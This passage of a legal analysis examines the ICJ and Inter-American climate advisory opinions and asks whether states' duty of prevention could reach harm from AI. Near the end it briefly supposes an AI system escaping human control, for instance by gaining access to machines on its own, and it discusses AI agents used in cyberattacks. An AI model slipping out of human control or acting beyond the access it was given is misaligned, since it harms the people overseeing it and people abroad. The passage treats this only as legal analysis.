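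The Inter-American wording is also stronger in other respects. States "must" act, whereas the Court wrote only "should". The wording does not expressly require plausible indications, and it requires "effective" measures rather than the "cost-effective" ones in the Rio Declaration, although a state's circumstances still affect the scale and cost of what it must do. The threshold of harm is less clear, because paragraph 229 refers to "severe or irreversible" damage in one sentence and "severe and irreversible" damage in another. The second version would exclude severe damage that people could later repair.

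### The declaration of Judges Bhandari and Cleveland

Judges Bhandari and Cleveland of the International Court of Justice agreed with the opinion but wrote in a joint declaration that the Court could have taken a stronger position on fossil fuels, given their "outsized" role in human-caused emissions. *The ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* (Savaresi and McVey, 2025) reports that the judges relied on the IPCC, the International Energy Agency and state practice, including a Norwegian court case about oil and gas.

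As Foster recounts, the judges wrote that fossil fuel production is "on a collision course with the scientific consensus". Emissions from existing fossil fuel infrastructure would take warming beyond 1.5°C, which leaves no room for new extraction projects. Yet states plan to produce more than twice as much fossil fuel in 2030 as that limit allows.

The judges concluded that, besides a phase-out, states must account for and redress the later consequences of producing, licensing and subsidising fossil fuels. For a coal exporter, those consequences would include emissions from power stations abroad that burn its coal.

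If the declaration is right, a state would find it very difficult to justify licensing any new oil field. The majority's wording is less restrictive, because a licence only "may" be wrongful and a state's duties depend on its circumstances. The declaration is a serious argument about what the majority's principles imply, but only two of the fourteen judges made it, so states cannot treat it as the Court's answer.

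### How much the Court said about companies

Commentators disagree about how much the Court achieved. Savaresi and McVey write that it "stopped well short" of the Inter-American Court and note that it did not mention the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a non-binding standard under which companies should respect human rights. Van Asselt also finds the opinion restrained, since the Court did not give companies their own climate obligations or specify how states should regulate them. Nor did it address whether states must regulate what their companies do abroad. But he thinks it was unrealistic to expect more and calls the Court's statements a "helpful affirmation" of states' basic duties.

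Foster, by contrast, describes the duty to regulate private actors as the opinion's "golden thread". The duty appears in the Court's treatment of the Paris Agreement, customary law, human rights and state responsibility.

Foster's point that the duty is central is compatible with the critics' point that the Court gave little detail about it. The General Assembly asked about the obligations of states, which helps explain why the Court did not set out separate duties for companies. The Court could still have said more about what adequate regulation includes. Without that guidance, a government can more easily defend weak rules as a legitimate choice.

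In August 2025, Savaresi and McVey criticised a proposal to relax an EU law that required companies to adopt and carry out credible plans for reducing emissions. Under the proposal, companies would still have had to write a plan, but not to show that they were carrying it out. Savaresi and McVey warned that the change risked diverging from states' international obligations.

The Court's reasoning partly supports their warning, because it requires effective enforcement and monitoring. But it does not require states to use corporate plans for this, so weakening one law would not by itself prove a breach. A complainant would have to show that the remaining rules, including any carbon price or limits on industrial emissions, were inadequate. The Inter-American Court lists the laws that states must have, so a complainant relying on that list could start by pointing to the missing rule.

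## The legal weight of the opinions and how compliance would be judged

Neither the Court nor the Tribunal ordered any state to do anything. Advisory proceedings have no defendant, so the judges do not find a particular state in breach and cannot award compensation. Lawyers therefore usually call advisory opinions non-binding, a label that Hunter and colleagues consider misleading. An opinion creates no duties, but it interprets treaties and customary rules that already bind states. Disregarding the opinion is not itself a breach, but failing to meet an obligation that the Court described correctly is.

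For states that are not parties to a case, a judgment is also authoritative evidence of the law, much as an advisory opinion is. Under Article 59 of the Court's Statute, a judgment binds only the parties, and the Court does not have to follow its earlier decisions. In practice, however, the Court rarely departs from its own reasoning, so a government that expects a lawsuit would be unwise to count on a different answer. The Seabed Chamber's 2011 opinion was not binding, but both the Tribunal and the Court adopted its reasoning on precaution.

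The ICJ's opinion was unanimous, which adds some weight. According to UCLouvain's *ICJ, Advisory Opinion of 23 July 2025*, it was only the fifth unanimous opinion of the 29 the Court has given. Advisory opinions have a stronger effect in the Inter-American system, where many states accept a doctrine called conventionality control. Under this doctrine, national authorities must follow the Inter-American Court's interpretation of the American Convention, including in its advisory opinions.

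### Use by courts since July 2025

National courts are most likely to apply the opinions because they hear most climate cases. Hunter and colleagues cite a count of more than 3,600 such cases in 62 countries, 249 of them filed in 2025. Cornerstone Barristers' *How the Climate Change Advisory Opinion from the International Court of Justice* (2026) describes three rulings that cite the Court.

In September 2025, Canada's Federal Court ruled on a claim by hereditary chiefs of the Wet'suwet'en people against the federal government's climate policy. It held that the Court's advisory opinion does not bind Canadian courts but can influence how they interpret domestic law, particularly on constitutional rights. It still struck out the amended claim as too broad, but allowed the chiefs to redraft it.

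In a case about Bonaire, a Caribbean island that is part of the Netherlands, the District Court of The Hague held on 28 January 2026 that the Dutch government was acting unlawfully by doing too little to help limit warming to 1.5°C and by failing to protect the islanders adequately. It ordered stronger measures, and an appeal is pending. The judges cited the International Court of Justice's advisory opinion when discussing obligations of conduct and of result, including its statement that adopting a policy "as a mere formality" is not enough. But the breaches they found were of the European Convention on Human Rights, so the opinion supported the ruling but was not its legal basis.

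A Paris court relied on the opinion more heavily in June 2026, in a case against the oil company TotalEnergies. A 2017 French law requires large companies to publish and carry out a "vigilance plan" for preventing serious harm to human rights and the environment. TotalEnergies argued that the law could not cover global warming, which no single company controls, and that the Paris Agreement binds only states. The court rejected both arguments. It cited the opinion, among other decisions, in concluding that "environment" in the law includes the climate. It also gave the company six months to add the emissions from burning its fuels to its plan. To require those emissions, it relied on other authorities, including a UK Supreme Court judgment.

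The French case shows how an opinion addressed to states can affect a company. The company's duty came from a French statute, and the judges used the opinion in deciding how far the statute extended. In a country without such a statute, a claimant would need another domestic rule to connect the opinion to a company.

The climate opinions have also begun to appear in international proceedings. IGSD's *Judicial Responses to the Advisory Opinion* records that the European Court of Human Rights has cited the Inter-American Court's opinion as one of several authorities for assessing projects that risk large emissions. Armenia filed the opinion of the International Court of Justice as a legal exhibit in an arbitration. A filing shows only that one party thought the opinion useful, and it carries much less weight than a tribunal relying on the opinion. In August 2026, the African Court on Human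 and Peoples' Rights had a request for its own climate opinion pending.

The International Law Commission may prove the most influential user of the Court's opinion, because courts often rely on the Commission's work. Papadaki (*In a general manner*, 2026) reports that the opinion features in every topic on the Commission's current programme. These topics include due diligence, with a first report dated 4 March 2026, and compensation, with a report dated 10 March.

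### The General Assembly's response

On 20 May 2026, the General Assembly adopted a resolution welcoming the Court's opinion. United Nations University's *Cases of Practice* (2024), updated in 2026, lists the resolution as 80/263. The United Nations voting record shows 141 states in favour, 8 against and 28 abstaining. Belarus, Iran, Israel, Liberia, Russia, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Yemen voted against. China, Japan, Brazil and the United Kingdom voted in favour, while India, South Africa and Türkiye abstained.

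In the United Nations text put to the vote, the Assembly describes the opinion as "an authoritative contribution to the clarification of existing international law". It calls on all states to comply with their obligations "as identified by the Court", including the duty of prevention with its stringent standard of due diligence. Precaution appears only in the preamble, in a list of the Court's guiding principles. The vote therefore gives much more support to the duty of prevention than to any particular view of what precaution requires.

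Northeastern University School of Law's *UN General Assembly Adopts Resolution Endorsing Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* (2026) describes the resolution as a legally non-binding affirmation of what states believe the law requires. Such beliefs are one of the two elements of customary international law. The votes of Japan and Australia are notable because both had argued before the Court, according to a commentary that Hunter and colleagues reprint, that the climate treaties alone govern the subject, yet they voted for a text that acknowledges the Court's contrary finding. But a vote for a negotiated text does not prove that a state accepts every statement in it, and some states may have voted for this one mainly out of solidarity with small islands.

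Arab News' *UN votes to support strong action on climate change* (2026) reports that the United States campaigned against the resolution. According to UN Transcripts' *General Assembly* (2026), the US representative objected during the debate that the opinion was not binding and had been given without the consent that a dispute between states requires. The representative also argued that the Court was wrong on the law because the climate treaties are the only source of climate obligations and no customary duty protects the global climate as a whole. Saudi Arabia objected to any continuing process for implementing a non-binding opinion.

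The objection about consent is correct but settles little, because the Court claimed only to describe duties that states already had. The objection about custom is more serious. The older cases mostly concerned damage to neighbours or to shared rivers. The Court extended the duty to the climate by reasoning that the climate system is part of the environment, without first showing that states had treated their emissions as subject to it. Still, a state defending the American position in court would now have to overcome a unanimous opinion and the votes of 141 states.

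India gave a more moderate reason for abstaining. In *Adoption of the Resolution on the International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion*, Gahlot (2026) presents the Framework Convention and the Paris Agreement as the agreed structure for climate action. A state can hold that view without rejecting the duty of prevention, since the resolution also calls these treaties the primary forums for negotiation.

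The Assembly created no procedure for judging individual states. It asked the Secretary-General to report, during the session that begins in September 2027, on ways to advance compliance, but "without implying any determination of responsibility". It will return to the subject in the following session. Climate Rights International, in *UN* (2026), criticised the lack of a stronger mandate. Any finding that a particular state has breached its duty will therefore have to come from a court or tribunal.

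### Why due diligence is hard to judge

Such a court would have to decide what was reasonable in the state's own circumstances. The International Court of Justice acknowledged in *Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* (2025) that this "may be a complex operation". Suppose a country cuts its emissions by 20 per cent in a decade. Whether that was its best effort depends on its wealth, industries and geography, and on what its voters would accept. The opinion does not explain how to combine these factors.

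One way to judge compliance is to calculate a state's fair share of the worldwide cut in emissions and compare it with what the state has done. The Dutch Supreme Court did something similar in the *Urgenda* case in 2019, when it required the Netherlands to cut emissions by 25 per cent from 1990 levels by 2020. Mayer (2026), in *The ICJ's application of customary international law to climate change mitigation*, notes that few courts have followed *Urgenda*. Most courts worried that setting a national target was beyond their role or their ability to weigh climate policy against other priorities.

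Judge Nolte shared that concern. In his declaration, he rejected deriving "fixed quantitative mitigation obligations" from a state's general customary duty alone, because courts would then have to make climate policy. His caution seems justified, since any national figure depends on how much weight to give past emissions, population and wealth, and states have never agreed on that. But he referred to custom "alone", which leaves room for a figure that a state has accepted by treaty or set for itself.

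Judge Xue stressed that domestic situations "differ considerably", especially between developed and developing countries. A court that used one checklist for Germany and Bangladesh could therefore mistake poverty for negligence. Judges Bhandari and Cleveland added that differences in capability do not exempt any state from the measures that it can take and that stringent due diligence requires. A state's circumstances therefore affect how much a court may expect of it, but the court can still review its conduct.

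### Mayer's set of indicia

Mayer proposes that courts judge a state's overall effort by indicia, the signs that a diligent state would normally show. A court would start from the state's own account of its fair share rather than calculate one itself. It would then examine whether the state's conduct is consistent with that account and whether the state has met its more specific obligations.

A diligent state could be expected to have a long-term strategy, medium-term targets that reflect global goals, and policies that can meet those targets. It would also assess the effects of major projects and submit the reports the climate treaties require. Non-binding standards can count too, if any diligent state would follow them. Mayer gives the example of the 2023 decision in which the parties to the Paris Agreement called for a transition away from fossil fuels in energy systems.

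A single failure would not normally decide the case, but repeated failures would create a rebuttable presumption that the state is not exercising due diligence. Suppose a government promises to halve emissions by 2035 but has no policy for transport, its largest source. It also approves several power stations without assessing their emissions, and twice fails to publish its emissions inventory. A court could presume a breach without deciding how many tonnes the state should have cut. The government might rebut the presumption by showing, for example, that a war had disrupted its administration.

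Mayer finds support for this in paragraph 300 of the opinion, where the Court says that the relevant elements "individually and in combination" help to identify the right standard of conduct. Mayer accepts that the Court only hinted at the method. The European Court of Human Rights used a similar approach in April 2024 in *KlimaSeniorinnen*, a case brought by a group of older Swiss women. That court found "critical lacunae", or serious gaps, in Switzerland's climate rules and concluded that the state had not met its obligations.

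The presumption is compatible with the ruling in *Pulp Mills* that precaution does not reverse the burden of proof. The complaining state would still have to prove the failures before the other state had to explain them. The method is also consistent with Nolte's caution, because the court sets no emissions target, and it can be consistent with Xue's if judges choose indicia that suit the state's means.

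Its main weakness is that a state can do well on many of the indicia while doing little for the climate. A rich government with an unambitious target, consistent policies and complete reports might pass, while one that aimed high and fell short might appear negligent. Requiring targets to reflect global goals reduces this problem but brings back the question of how much each state should contribute. Mayer acknowledges that courts would have to decide which indicia to use and how to weigh them.

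Many of the indicia come from the climate treaties. The Court treated full compliance with those treaties as a favourable sign that a state complies with custom, but not as conclusive, and Judges Charlesworth, Brant, Cleveland and Aurescu stressed in a joint declaration that it creates no automatic presumption. A state outside the treaties that does not co-operate in an equivalent way bears "the full burden" of showing that its policies meet its customary duties. This could matter for the United States, which has decided to leave the Paris Agreement again.

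### Who may bring a claim

In paragraphs 439 to 443, the Court held that states owe climate obligations *erga omnes*, to all states together, so a state can bring a claim even if it has not suffered damage itself. The Court reasoned that all states have a common interest in protecting shared environmental goods such as the atmosphere and the high seas. Obligations under the climate treaties are *erga omnes partes*: each party owes them to all the other parties.

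A state that has not been injured can ask for less than an injured one. It cannot claim reparation for itself, but it may ask the responsible state to compensate the victims.

| Claim | Who may make it | Proof of damage |
|---|---|---|
| An end to a continuing breach | Any state to which the obligation is owed | Not needed |
| Guarantees against repetition, where circumstances require them | Any state to which the obligation is owed | Not needed |
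| Reparation, including compensation | An injured state for itself, or another state on behalf of the victims | Needed, with a causal link to the breach |

Landlocked Austria could therefore complain about another state's failure to regulate its coal industry and ask for better regulation, even if it could not trace any damage of its own to that industry's emissions.

Even if a state has the right to complain, Papadaki points out that a court can hear the case only if the states involved have consented to its jurisdiction. The United States withdrew its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in the 1980s, so a claimant would need a treaty in which the United States had agreed to have disputes heard there. The Convention on the Law of the Sea offers more opportunities, because its parties accept compulsory settlement of many disputes, but the United States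 has not joined it. The states most willing to reject the Court's reasoning may therefore be difficult to sue.

### Damage and causation

The Court considered its existing causation test for compensation flexible enough for climate change, because the required link between breach and damage may vary with the rule broken and the nature of the injury. It acknowledged that this link is more tenuous for climate change than for local pollution. But a state can still owe compensation for its part in damage that has several causes, and a court can divide responsibility among states.

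Suppose a storm does $100 million of damage to an island, and scientists attribute $40 million of that to climate change. The state being sued produced 2 per cent of the emissions responsible, and due diligence would have avoided half of its share. If a court divided the $40 million in proportion to emissions and held the state liable only for the avoidable half of its share, the state would owe $400,000. The Court prescribed no such formula, and the parties could dispute each of these figures. The example suggests that a claim against one state could succeed and still recover only a small part of the loss.

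If the exact extent of the damage is uncertain, a court may exceptionally award a global sum, a single amount within the range the evidence supports. The Court did this in 2022, when it ordered Uganda to compensate the Democratic Republic of the Congo for damage from armed conflict. This helps a claimant who cannot establish the precise loss, but only if it can establish the causal link.

The responsible state can also make reparation by rebuilding damaged infrastructure, restoring an ecosystem or formally apologising. A court's declaration that the state acted wrongfully can itself be a remedy, and a small island may find it easier to obtain than compensation.

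### The charge of vagueness

Some of the sharpest criticism came from within the Court. Judge Yusuf argued that his colleagues had changed the question. The General Assembly had asked about states whose conduct harmed the climate and about the vulnerable countries that suffered, but the Court gave a general account of responsibility, which he compared to a "scholarly dissertation". Judge Nolte compared parts of the opinion to the Delphic oracle and warned of "false hopes", because the Court had not been clear enough about how difficult climate litigation would be.

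Papadaki replies that this generality makes the opinion useful, because later courts and the International Law Commission can build on it case by case. The Commission's frequent use of the opinion supports that reply. But in its report on due diligence, the Commission credits the advisory opinions with clarifying which factors a court should consider, and Papadaki finds that the report does not clearly identify those factors. Such a general rule can leave governments unsure what they have to do now, even if it is a sound basis for later law.

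Yusuf's criticism is strongest on remedies, where vulnerable states wanted a more specific answer. It is less convincing on breach, because judging due diligence requires a state's individual record. The Court had no such records before it, so it could hardly have decided which governments had failed.

Neither the Tribunal nor the Court let science alone determine what states must do. Picolotti and colleagues therefore overstate the courts' position when they describe the IPCC's findings as "binding benchmarks" in an essay that Hunter and colleagues reprint.

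*What Impact for the ICJ's Ambitious Climate Case* (Tabak, 2026) found in April 2026 that the ICJ opinion had led to limited concrete policy advances. Governments had had only nine months since the opinion to change their laws, and litigation usually takes years. *A tool for turbulent times?* (Bauer, Makomere and Mbeva, 2026) recommends using the opinion as a tool of climate diplomacy, not as a substitute for it. Two of the three national rulings that Cornerstone Barristers describes ordered a government or a company to do more, and both relied on domestic or European law.

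## Whether the duty of prevention covers harm from AI

The duty of prevention, as the Court states it, protects the environment. People who worry about advanced AI mostly fear other kinds of harm, such as deaths from an engineered disease or hackers shutting down a hospital. Whether the reasoning of the climate opinions extends to AI therefore depends on whether states owe each other a wider duty to prevent harm across borders. Older cases give some support for such a duty, and many governments accept a version of it for cyberspace. But that version demands less than the climate opinions do, and the United States, where many leading developers operate, does not accept it as binding.

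### Emissions from data centres

Both opinions, as they stand, cover the greenhouse gas emissions from AI. Companies train and run their models in data centres, which cause emissions when their electricity comes from fossil fuels. A private data centre is within a state's jurisdiction, just as a steelworks is, so the state must regulate its emissions with stringent due diligence. The largest data centres may also be significant enough to need their own climate assessments.

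Reliable figures for these emissions are scarce. The preprint *Extraterritorial Environmental Accountability of AI Data Centers* covers 247 AI projects announced between 2018 and 2025 and estimates their first-year "leakage" of carbon dioxide at 21.4 million tonnes. Its figure for emissions per unit of electricity is far too high to be credible, so the total may also be unreliable.

In any case, this duty would do little about dangerous models. A company could satisfy a strict emissions law by running its data centres on solar power and still train a model that helps people build weapons.

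### General and environmental wording in the older cases

In paragraph 272 of its climate opinion, the International Court of Justice traced the duty of prevention through four earlier rulings, only one of which uses fully general wording.

| Ruling | What a state must not allow | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| *Trail Smelter* (1941) | Serious injury by fumes to another state's territory, or to "properties or persons therein" | One type of pollution, but any person or property |
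| *Corfu Channel* (1949) | Use of its territory, with its knowledge, for acts contrary to other states' rights | General |
| Nuclear weapons opinion (1996) | Activities that fail to respect the environment of other states or of areas beyond national control | Environmental |
| *Pulp Mills* (2010) | Activities that cause significant damage to another state's environment | Environmental |

In *Trail Smelter*, fumes from a Canadian smelter drifted into the United States, and the arbitrators' rule protected people and property as well as nature.

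*Corfu Channel* arose in 1946, when mines in Albanian waters badly damaged British warships and killed 44 sailors. The Court held that Albania knew about the minefield and should have warned the ships. Kenny (2023) quotes the three principles on which the Court relied: elementary considerations of humanity, the freedom of maritime communication, and the obligation concerning the use of territory. The wording of the obligation concerning territory does not limit it to ships, mines or the environment.

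The *Corfu Channel* rule covers a broad range of harm, but it requires a state to act only when the state knows, or has reason to know, of an act contrary to another state's rights. The duty of prevention also covers lawful activities, and a risk is enough to trigger it. The Court attached precaution to the duty of prevention and not to the *Corfu Channel* rule. Anyone who argues that *Corfu Channel* creates a precautionary duty to regulate AI therefore has to justify combining the subject matter of that rule with the threshold of the duty of prevention.

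The Court could have adopted a wider rule. According to paragraph 133, most participants argued that the duty of prevention applies to climate change partly because of "the general nature of the no harm principle", from which the Court had derived the duty. Others replied that the duty covers only direct harm from one country to another. In paragraph 134 the Court agreed that the duty applies to climate change, but it relied on its 1996 statement about the environment beyond national control. It therefore extended the duty to harm in more places, but not to more kinds of harm.

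### The argument for a wider duty

The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on prevention are the best link between the two rules. They define harm as harm to people, property or the environment. If a chemical plant exploded and killed people in a neighbouring country, the articles would apply even if the explosion did not damage the environment. According to a United Nations note on their history, the articles came from a topic the Commission took up in 1978. Its title did not mention the environment and referred only to the "injurious consequences" of acts that international law does not prohibit.

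In *Due Regard for Future Generations*, Foster (2024) describes the no-harm obligation as a duty to protect the legal rights and interests of other states. She connects it with an old maxim that one should use one's property without injuring another's, and argues that the obligation matters more as the world's population becomes more interdependent. On this view, the environmental duty applies a general rule that could also cover harm from AI.

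Due diligence already applies in other fields. When the Court described it in paragraph 135 of the climate opinion, it quoted its 2007 judgment on the Genocide Convention, which requires states to employ "all means reasonably available to them". The same standard of conduct can therefore apply to very different duties, but this does not show that a state has a duty to prevent every kind of harm.

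Consistency is also a good reason for states to adopt a wider rule. It would be strange if a state had to protect the fish in a neighbour's river from a private company but not the people living on the bank. However, custom depends on what states do and accept as law, and they may have accepted broader duties for rivers than for software.

### The argument against a wider duty

Kenny argues that due diligence describes how carefully a state must carry out some other duty and is never an obligation on its own, so a lawyer must first identify that other duty. In his reading, the underlying rule in *Corfu Channel* was innocent passage, the right of foreign ships to cross a state's coastal waters. He also points out that the Court warned in its 2007 genocide judgment that the content of a duty to prevent varies between legal instruments, and said it was not establishing "a general jurisprudence".

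Kenny is right that due diligence needs an underlying duty. The Court's climate opinion is consistent with this, because it applies due diligence within the duty of prevention. Kenny's account of *Corfu Channel* is less convincing, because in that case the Court listed the obligation about the use of territory separately from the freedom of maritime communication, and said that "every State" has it.

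The Commission's articles cover only harm that arises through an activity's "physical consequences". The commentary gives the example of a weapons store, where the risk of an explosion qualifies because it comes from the physical properties of the contents, but the risk that someone will use the weapons in a war does not. Misuse of an AI model looks more like the use of the weapons than the explosion, since another person decides to cause the harm.

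The two climate opinions offer even less support for applying the duty of prevention to harm from AI. The Tribunal was interpreting a treaty about the sea, and the Court tied precaution to a duty that protects the environment.

Finally, there is little evidence that states follow or accept a wider customary rule for AI. The Council of Europe adopted the first binding treaty on AI risks in May 2024. The treaty requires each party to assess whether it needs a moratorium or ban on certain uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This requirement is much narrower than a general duty to prevent harm abroad.

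### The dispute over cyberspace

Cyberspace is the closest test of whether the duty extends beyond the environment. As with AI, private actors cause much of the harm, and that harm crosses borders through computer networks and often does not damage the environment. CCDCOE's *Due diligence*, a page in an online guide to international law in cyberspace, collects the positions governments published up to 2024.

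| Position on a binding duty in cyberspace | Who holds it |
|---|---|
| It exists | Austria, Costa Rica, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Romania, Sweden, Switzerland and the African Union |
| States have not established it | Israel, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States |
| Undecided | Canada |

The disagreement goes back partly to a 2015 report by a United Nations group of government experts. The group agreed that states "should not knowingly allow" others to use their territory to commit internationally wrongful acts by digital means, but listed this as a voluntary norm. The United Kingdom argues that states would not have called the norm non-binding if they already considered it law. Canada replies that agreement on a voluntary norm does not rule out a binding one, and is still studying the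 question.

The United States said in 2021 that it had not identified the state practice and acceptance as law needed for a general obligation. It added that a state notified of harmful activity coming from its territory "must take reasonable steps" to address it. New Zealand is "not yet convinced" that such an obligation exists. If a binding duty did apply, New Zealand would limit it to cases where the state actually knew of the activity.

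Norway takes one of the broadest positions. It considers that due diligence applies wherever hazardous activities risk harm across borders, "regardless of the nature of the activity", which on its face includes AI. But Norway also sees no legal basis for a general obligation to prevent cyber operations. In practice, it requires a state to act against an operation that the state knows or should know about.

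Most other supporters set similar limits. The harm must usually be serious and affect another state's rights, and several governments say a state does not have to monitor all activity on its networks. Ireland accepts a preventive element, but its example is a state that knows of an identifiable risk that people within its jurisdiction intend to carry out harmful cyber operations. Austria expects a state to have at least the basic infrastructure and capacity to respond. Such a duty would require a government to stop a known attack, but it would not clearly require the government to make a company obtain a licence years earlier because others might misuse its product.

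Costa Rica goes further and recognises a separate customary duty to prevent significant harm to people, property or the environment in other states, whether or not the activity is lawful. It believes this duty also covers non-physical harm, and gives disinformation campaigns as an example. If other states shared this view, the duty would cover most serious harm from AI, but few have said anything comparable. The Czech Republic and the Netherlands accept that harm need not be physical, though they apply this to acts that violate another state's rights.

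Scholars disagree as much as governments do. Kenny concludes that binding due diligence in cyberspace is a proposal for future law. In *'Cyber Due Diligence'*, Coco and de Souza Dias find a "patchwork" of protective obligations in existing international law, so their case does not depend on a single new rule. Kenny's conclusion has become harder to defend since he published it in December 2023. The African Union, with its 55 member states, adopted a common position in January 2024 that treats the duty as binding, and Austria and the Czech Republic published detailed positions in support later that year.

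Israel's objection is that governments can usually control or oversee the activities that environmental law covers, such as a polluting power plant, while cyberspace is mostly private and decentralised. That describes hackers well, but it is less true of a frontier AI developer, which is a known company that needs enormous computing facilities and in this respect is more like the power plant. A state could therefore reject due diligence for hackers on Israel's grounds and still accept it for AI development.

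China's position also matters because Chinese companies are among the main rivals of the American developers. China stated in 2021 that no state "shall knowingly allow" its territory to be used for digital activities that undermine national security or interests. The wording is mandatory, and other states could quote it back to China, but the statement does not mention due diligence or explain what a state would have to do.

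### Legal writing on AI and harm across borders

Three law professors, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, make the most direct argument that international law already requires states to regulate dangerous AI. Their paper, *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), examines what states must do about the possibility that AI could cause human extinction. They argue that precaution is a general principle of international law that applies beyond the environment. Their evidence includes treaties on chemicals and biotechnology, and a World Trade Organization agreement that lets members adopt provisional health measures when the science is insufficient. They also argue that precaution was always partly about protecting people, because the Rio Declaration places human beings "at the centre of concerns for sustainable development".

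This evidence shows that states use precaution in other fields, but usually because a particular treaty provides for it. The trade agreement permits precautionary measures without requiring them. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge a weaker reading of precaution, under which it only justifies regulation. That reading would help a government defend restrictions on AI products in a trade dispute, but it would not oblige an unwilling government to adopt them.

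They also cite the Tribunal's climate opinion on precaution, so scholars have already applied one of the two opinions to AI. But the passages they cite concern marine pollution, so the argument still depends on precaution being a general principle. In its opinion, issued four months after their article, the Court treats precaution as a guide to applying other rules and did not confirm that it is a general principle.

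The second part of their argument has a firmer basis, the right to life. Human rights law protects people directly, so there is no need to extend a duty that covers environmental harm. The Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main United Nations treaty on civil and political rights, requires due diligence against "reasonably foreseeable threats" to life. A state can breach this duty even if nobody dies. In a case against Australia, the Committee considered dangers from sea level rise that were 10 to 15 years away. The European Court of Human Rights has applied a similar duty to a waste site and a reservoir near people's homes.

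Druzin and colleagues accept that human rights law does not bind AI companies directly. But a state must protect people's lives from private companies as well as from its own officials. The threat does not have to come from a human being. The European Court of Human Rights has applied the duty to natural disasters, so it could presumably also cover an AI system that nobody controls.

This route also has weaknesses. The Committee's explicit reference to precaution concerns environmental damage and climate change, as does much of the Inter-American case law on precaution. A frontier model may threaten people on another continent, unlike waste sites and reservoirs, which are familiar dangers to people nearby. Druzin and colleagues argue that a state's duty extends to people abroad, but they rely on an Inter-American opinion about environmental harm, which states outside that system may not accept.

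Other writers take up narrower questions:

- **Use of AI.** Coco and Dias (2023), in *'Handle with Care'*, examine states' due diligence obligations when AI is put to use. Their chapter appears in a handbook on warfare, so its setting is quite different from a private company training a model.
- **Computing power.** Luo (2026) proposes that states fulfil their due diligence duties, "where applicable", by regulating the companies that provide computing power. These companies can identify customers, keep records and restrict access. The proposal explains how a state could carry out a duty, but leaves open whether the duty exists.
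- **Liability.** Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, argues that scholars have neglected compensation and responsibility after AI causes harm across borders, and looks to nuclear and environmental law for models. The search for models suggests that existing law does not yet provide a complete answer.

None of these works appears to apply the Court's climate opinion to dangerous AI models, so any account of how that opinion would treat particular AI harms is an interpretation.

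### Which rule could reach which harm

The duty the Court described depends on the type of harm, not on the technology that causes it. If an AI system caused a chemical spill that poisoned a river in another country, this environmental duty could apply without change. Non-environmental harms need a different rule or an extension of this one.

| Harm from AI | Rules that could reach it | Main difficulty |
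|---|---|---|
| Engineered pathogen | The 2001 articles; the right to life | Another person's misuse comes between the developer and the outbreak |
| Cyberattack on infrastructure | The *Corfu Channel* rule | States disagree about whether it binds them in cyberspace, and it usually requires knowledge of the attack |
| Loss of human control over a system | The 2001 articles; the right to life; the Court's duty for any environmental damage | Nobody has tested the articles on software |
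| Economic or informational harm | The *Corfu Channel* rule, if the act violates another state's rights | Most such harm violates no right of another state |

A disease caused by an engineered pathogen harms people physically and spreads across borders on its own. *Pandemic as Transboundary Harm* (Miller, 2023) uses *Trail Smelter* to consider what responsibility China might bear for the COVID-19 pandemic, so the idea that the duty of prevention covers disease is not new. The duty fits a laboratory leak best, because the danger comes from the laboratory's own work.

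The case against the state that hosts an AI developer is weaker. Suppose that state allows the release of a model, and a terrorist in another country uses it to design a virus, then makes and spreads the virus. Under the 2001 articles, the developer's state could argue that the outbreak was not a physical consequence of developing software. The right to life avoids this problem because it requires states to act against foreseeable threats to life, whatever form they take.

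A cyberattack that shuts down another country's power grid would probably violate that country's rights, so the *Corfu Channel* rule fits well if it applies in cyberspace at all. A state that knew criminals on its territory were using an AI model for the attack would have to take reasonable steps to stop them. The rule gives much less guidance about the company that built the model, particularly if the company and the criminals are in different countries. Marques (2026), in *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace*, notes that the internal processes of machine-learning systems are often difficult to follow. This could make it harder to establish whether a particular result was foreseeable.

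**Loss of human control.** Here the danger would come from the system itself rather than from a criminal or terrorist. This makes it closer than misuse to the explosion at the weapons store, so the 2001 articles fit it better. A state could still object that software has no physical properties of the relevant kind, and that any damage would come from the machines it controlled. That objection seems weak if the company connected the system to those machines, but stronger if the system gained access on its own.

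A catastrophe large enough to threaten humanity would very likely damage the environment too. It would be odd to describe a danger to billions of people as environmental harm, but a complaining state could then rely on the duty the Court already recognises for that part of the risk, without arguing for an extension.

**Economic or informational harm.** If a new AI product puts a foreign company out of business or causes unemployment abroad, the duty of prevention almost certainly does not apply. The International Law Commission limited its articles to physical consequences partly to exclude harm from economic policy. Disinformation is a closer case. Norway says a state could be accountable if it fails to act against operations such as election interference, and Costa Rica counts electoral interference as a violation of a state's sovereign rights. Under their approach, a state could be in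 breach if it knowingly let a company run a disinformation campaign against a foreign election. Ordinary falsehoods from a chatbot would be very unlikely to qualify.

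## Whether the evidence on AI risk is enough to trigger the duty

Even if the duty of prevention covers harm from AI, a state would owe nothing without evidence of a risk. The Court distinguishes three levels of evidence: plausible indications, reliable evidence, and generally recognised evidence that harm is highly probable. AI risks do not all reach the same level. Criminals already use AI in cyberattacks, whereas the evidence on biological weapons comes mainly from tests. Researchers have observed loss of human control on a small scale, but part of that risk is still a forecast.

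### Cyberattacks

On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, the government's authority on computer security, reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the attackers combine automated tools with cheap open models, which anyone can download, or with illicitly resold access to other models.

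The best reason to doubt that the evidence is enough comes from the Centre itself, which considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not novel, and thought good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen. AI may therefore have added little to an old danger. But attackers who can try far more systems will break into more of them, even if good security would have protected each one. The Court also accepted that many small acts can together create a risk of significant harm, so a state could not dismiss the rise in attacks merely because each one is ordinary.

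This is reliable evidence of a risk of significant harm. A complaining state might argue for the highest level, since the attacks are already happening. That would be harder to establish against a particular state hosting AI developers, because the attackers may be using models from elsewhere and a court would want to know how many of the attacks would have failed without AI.

### Biological misuse

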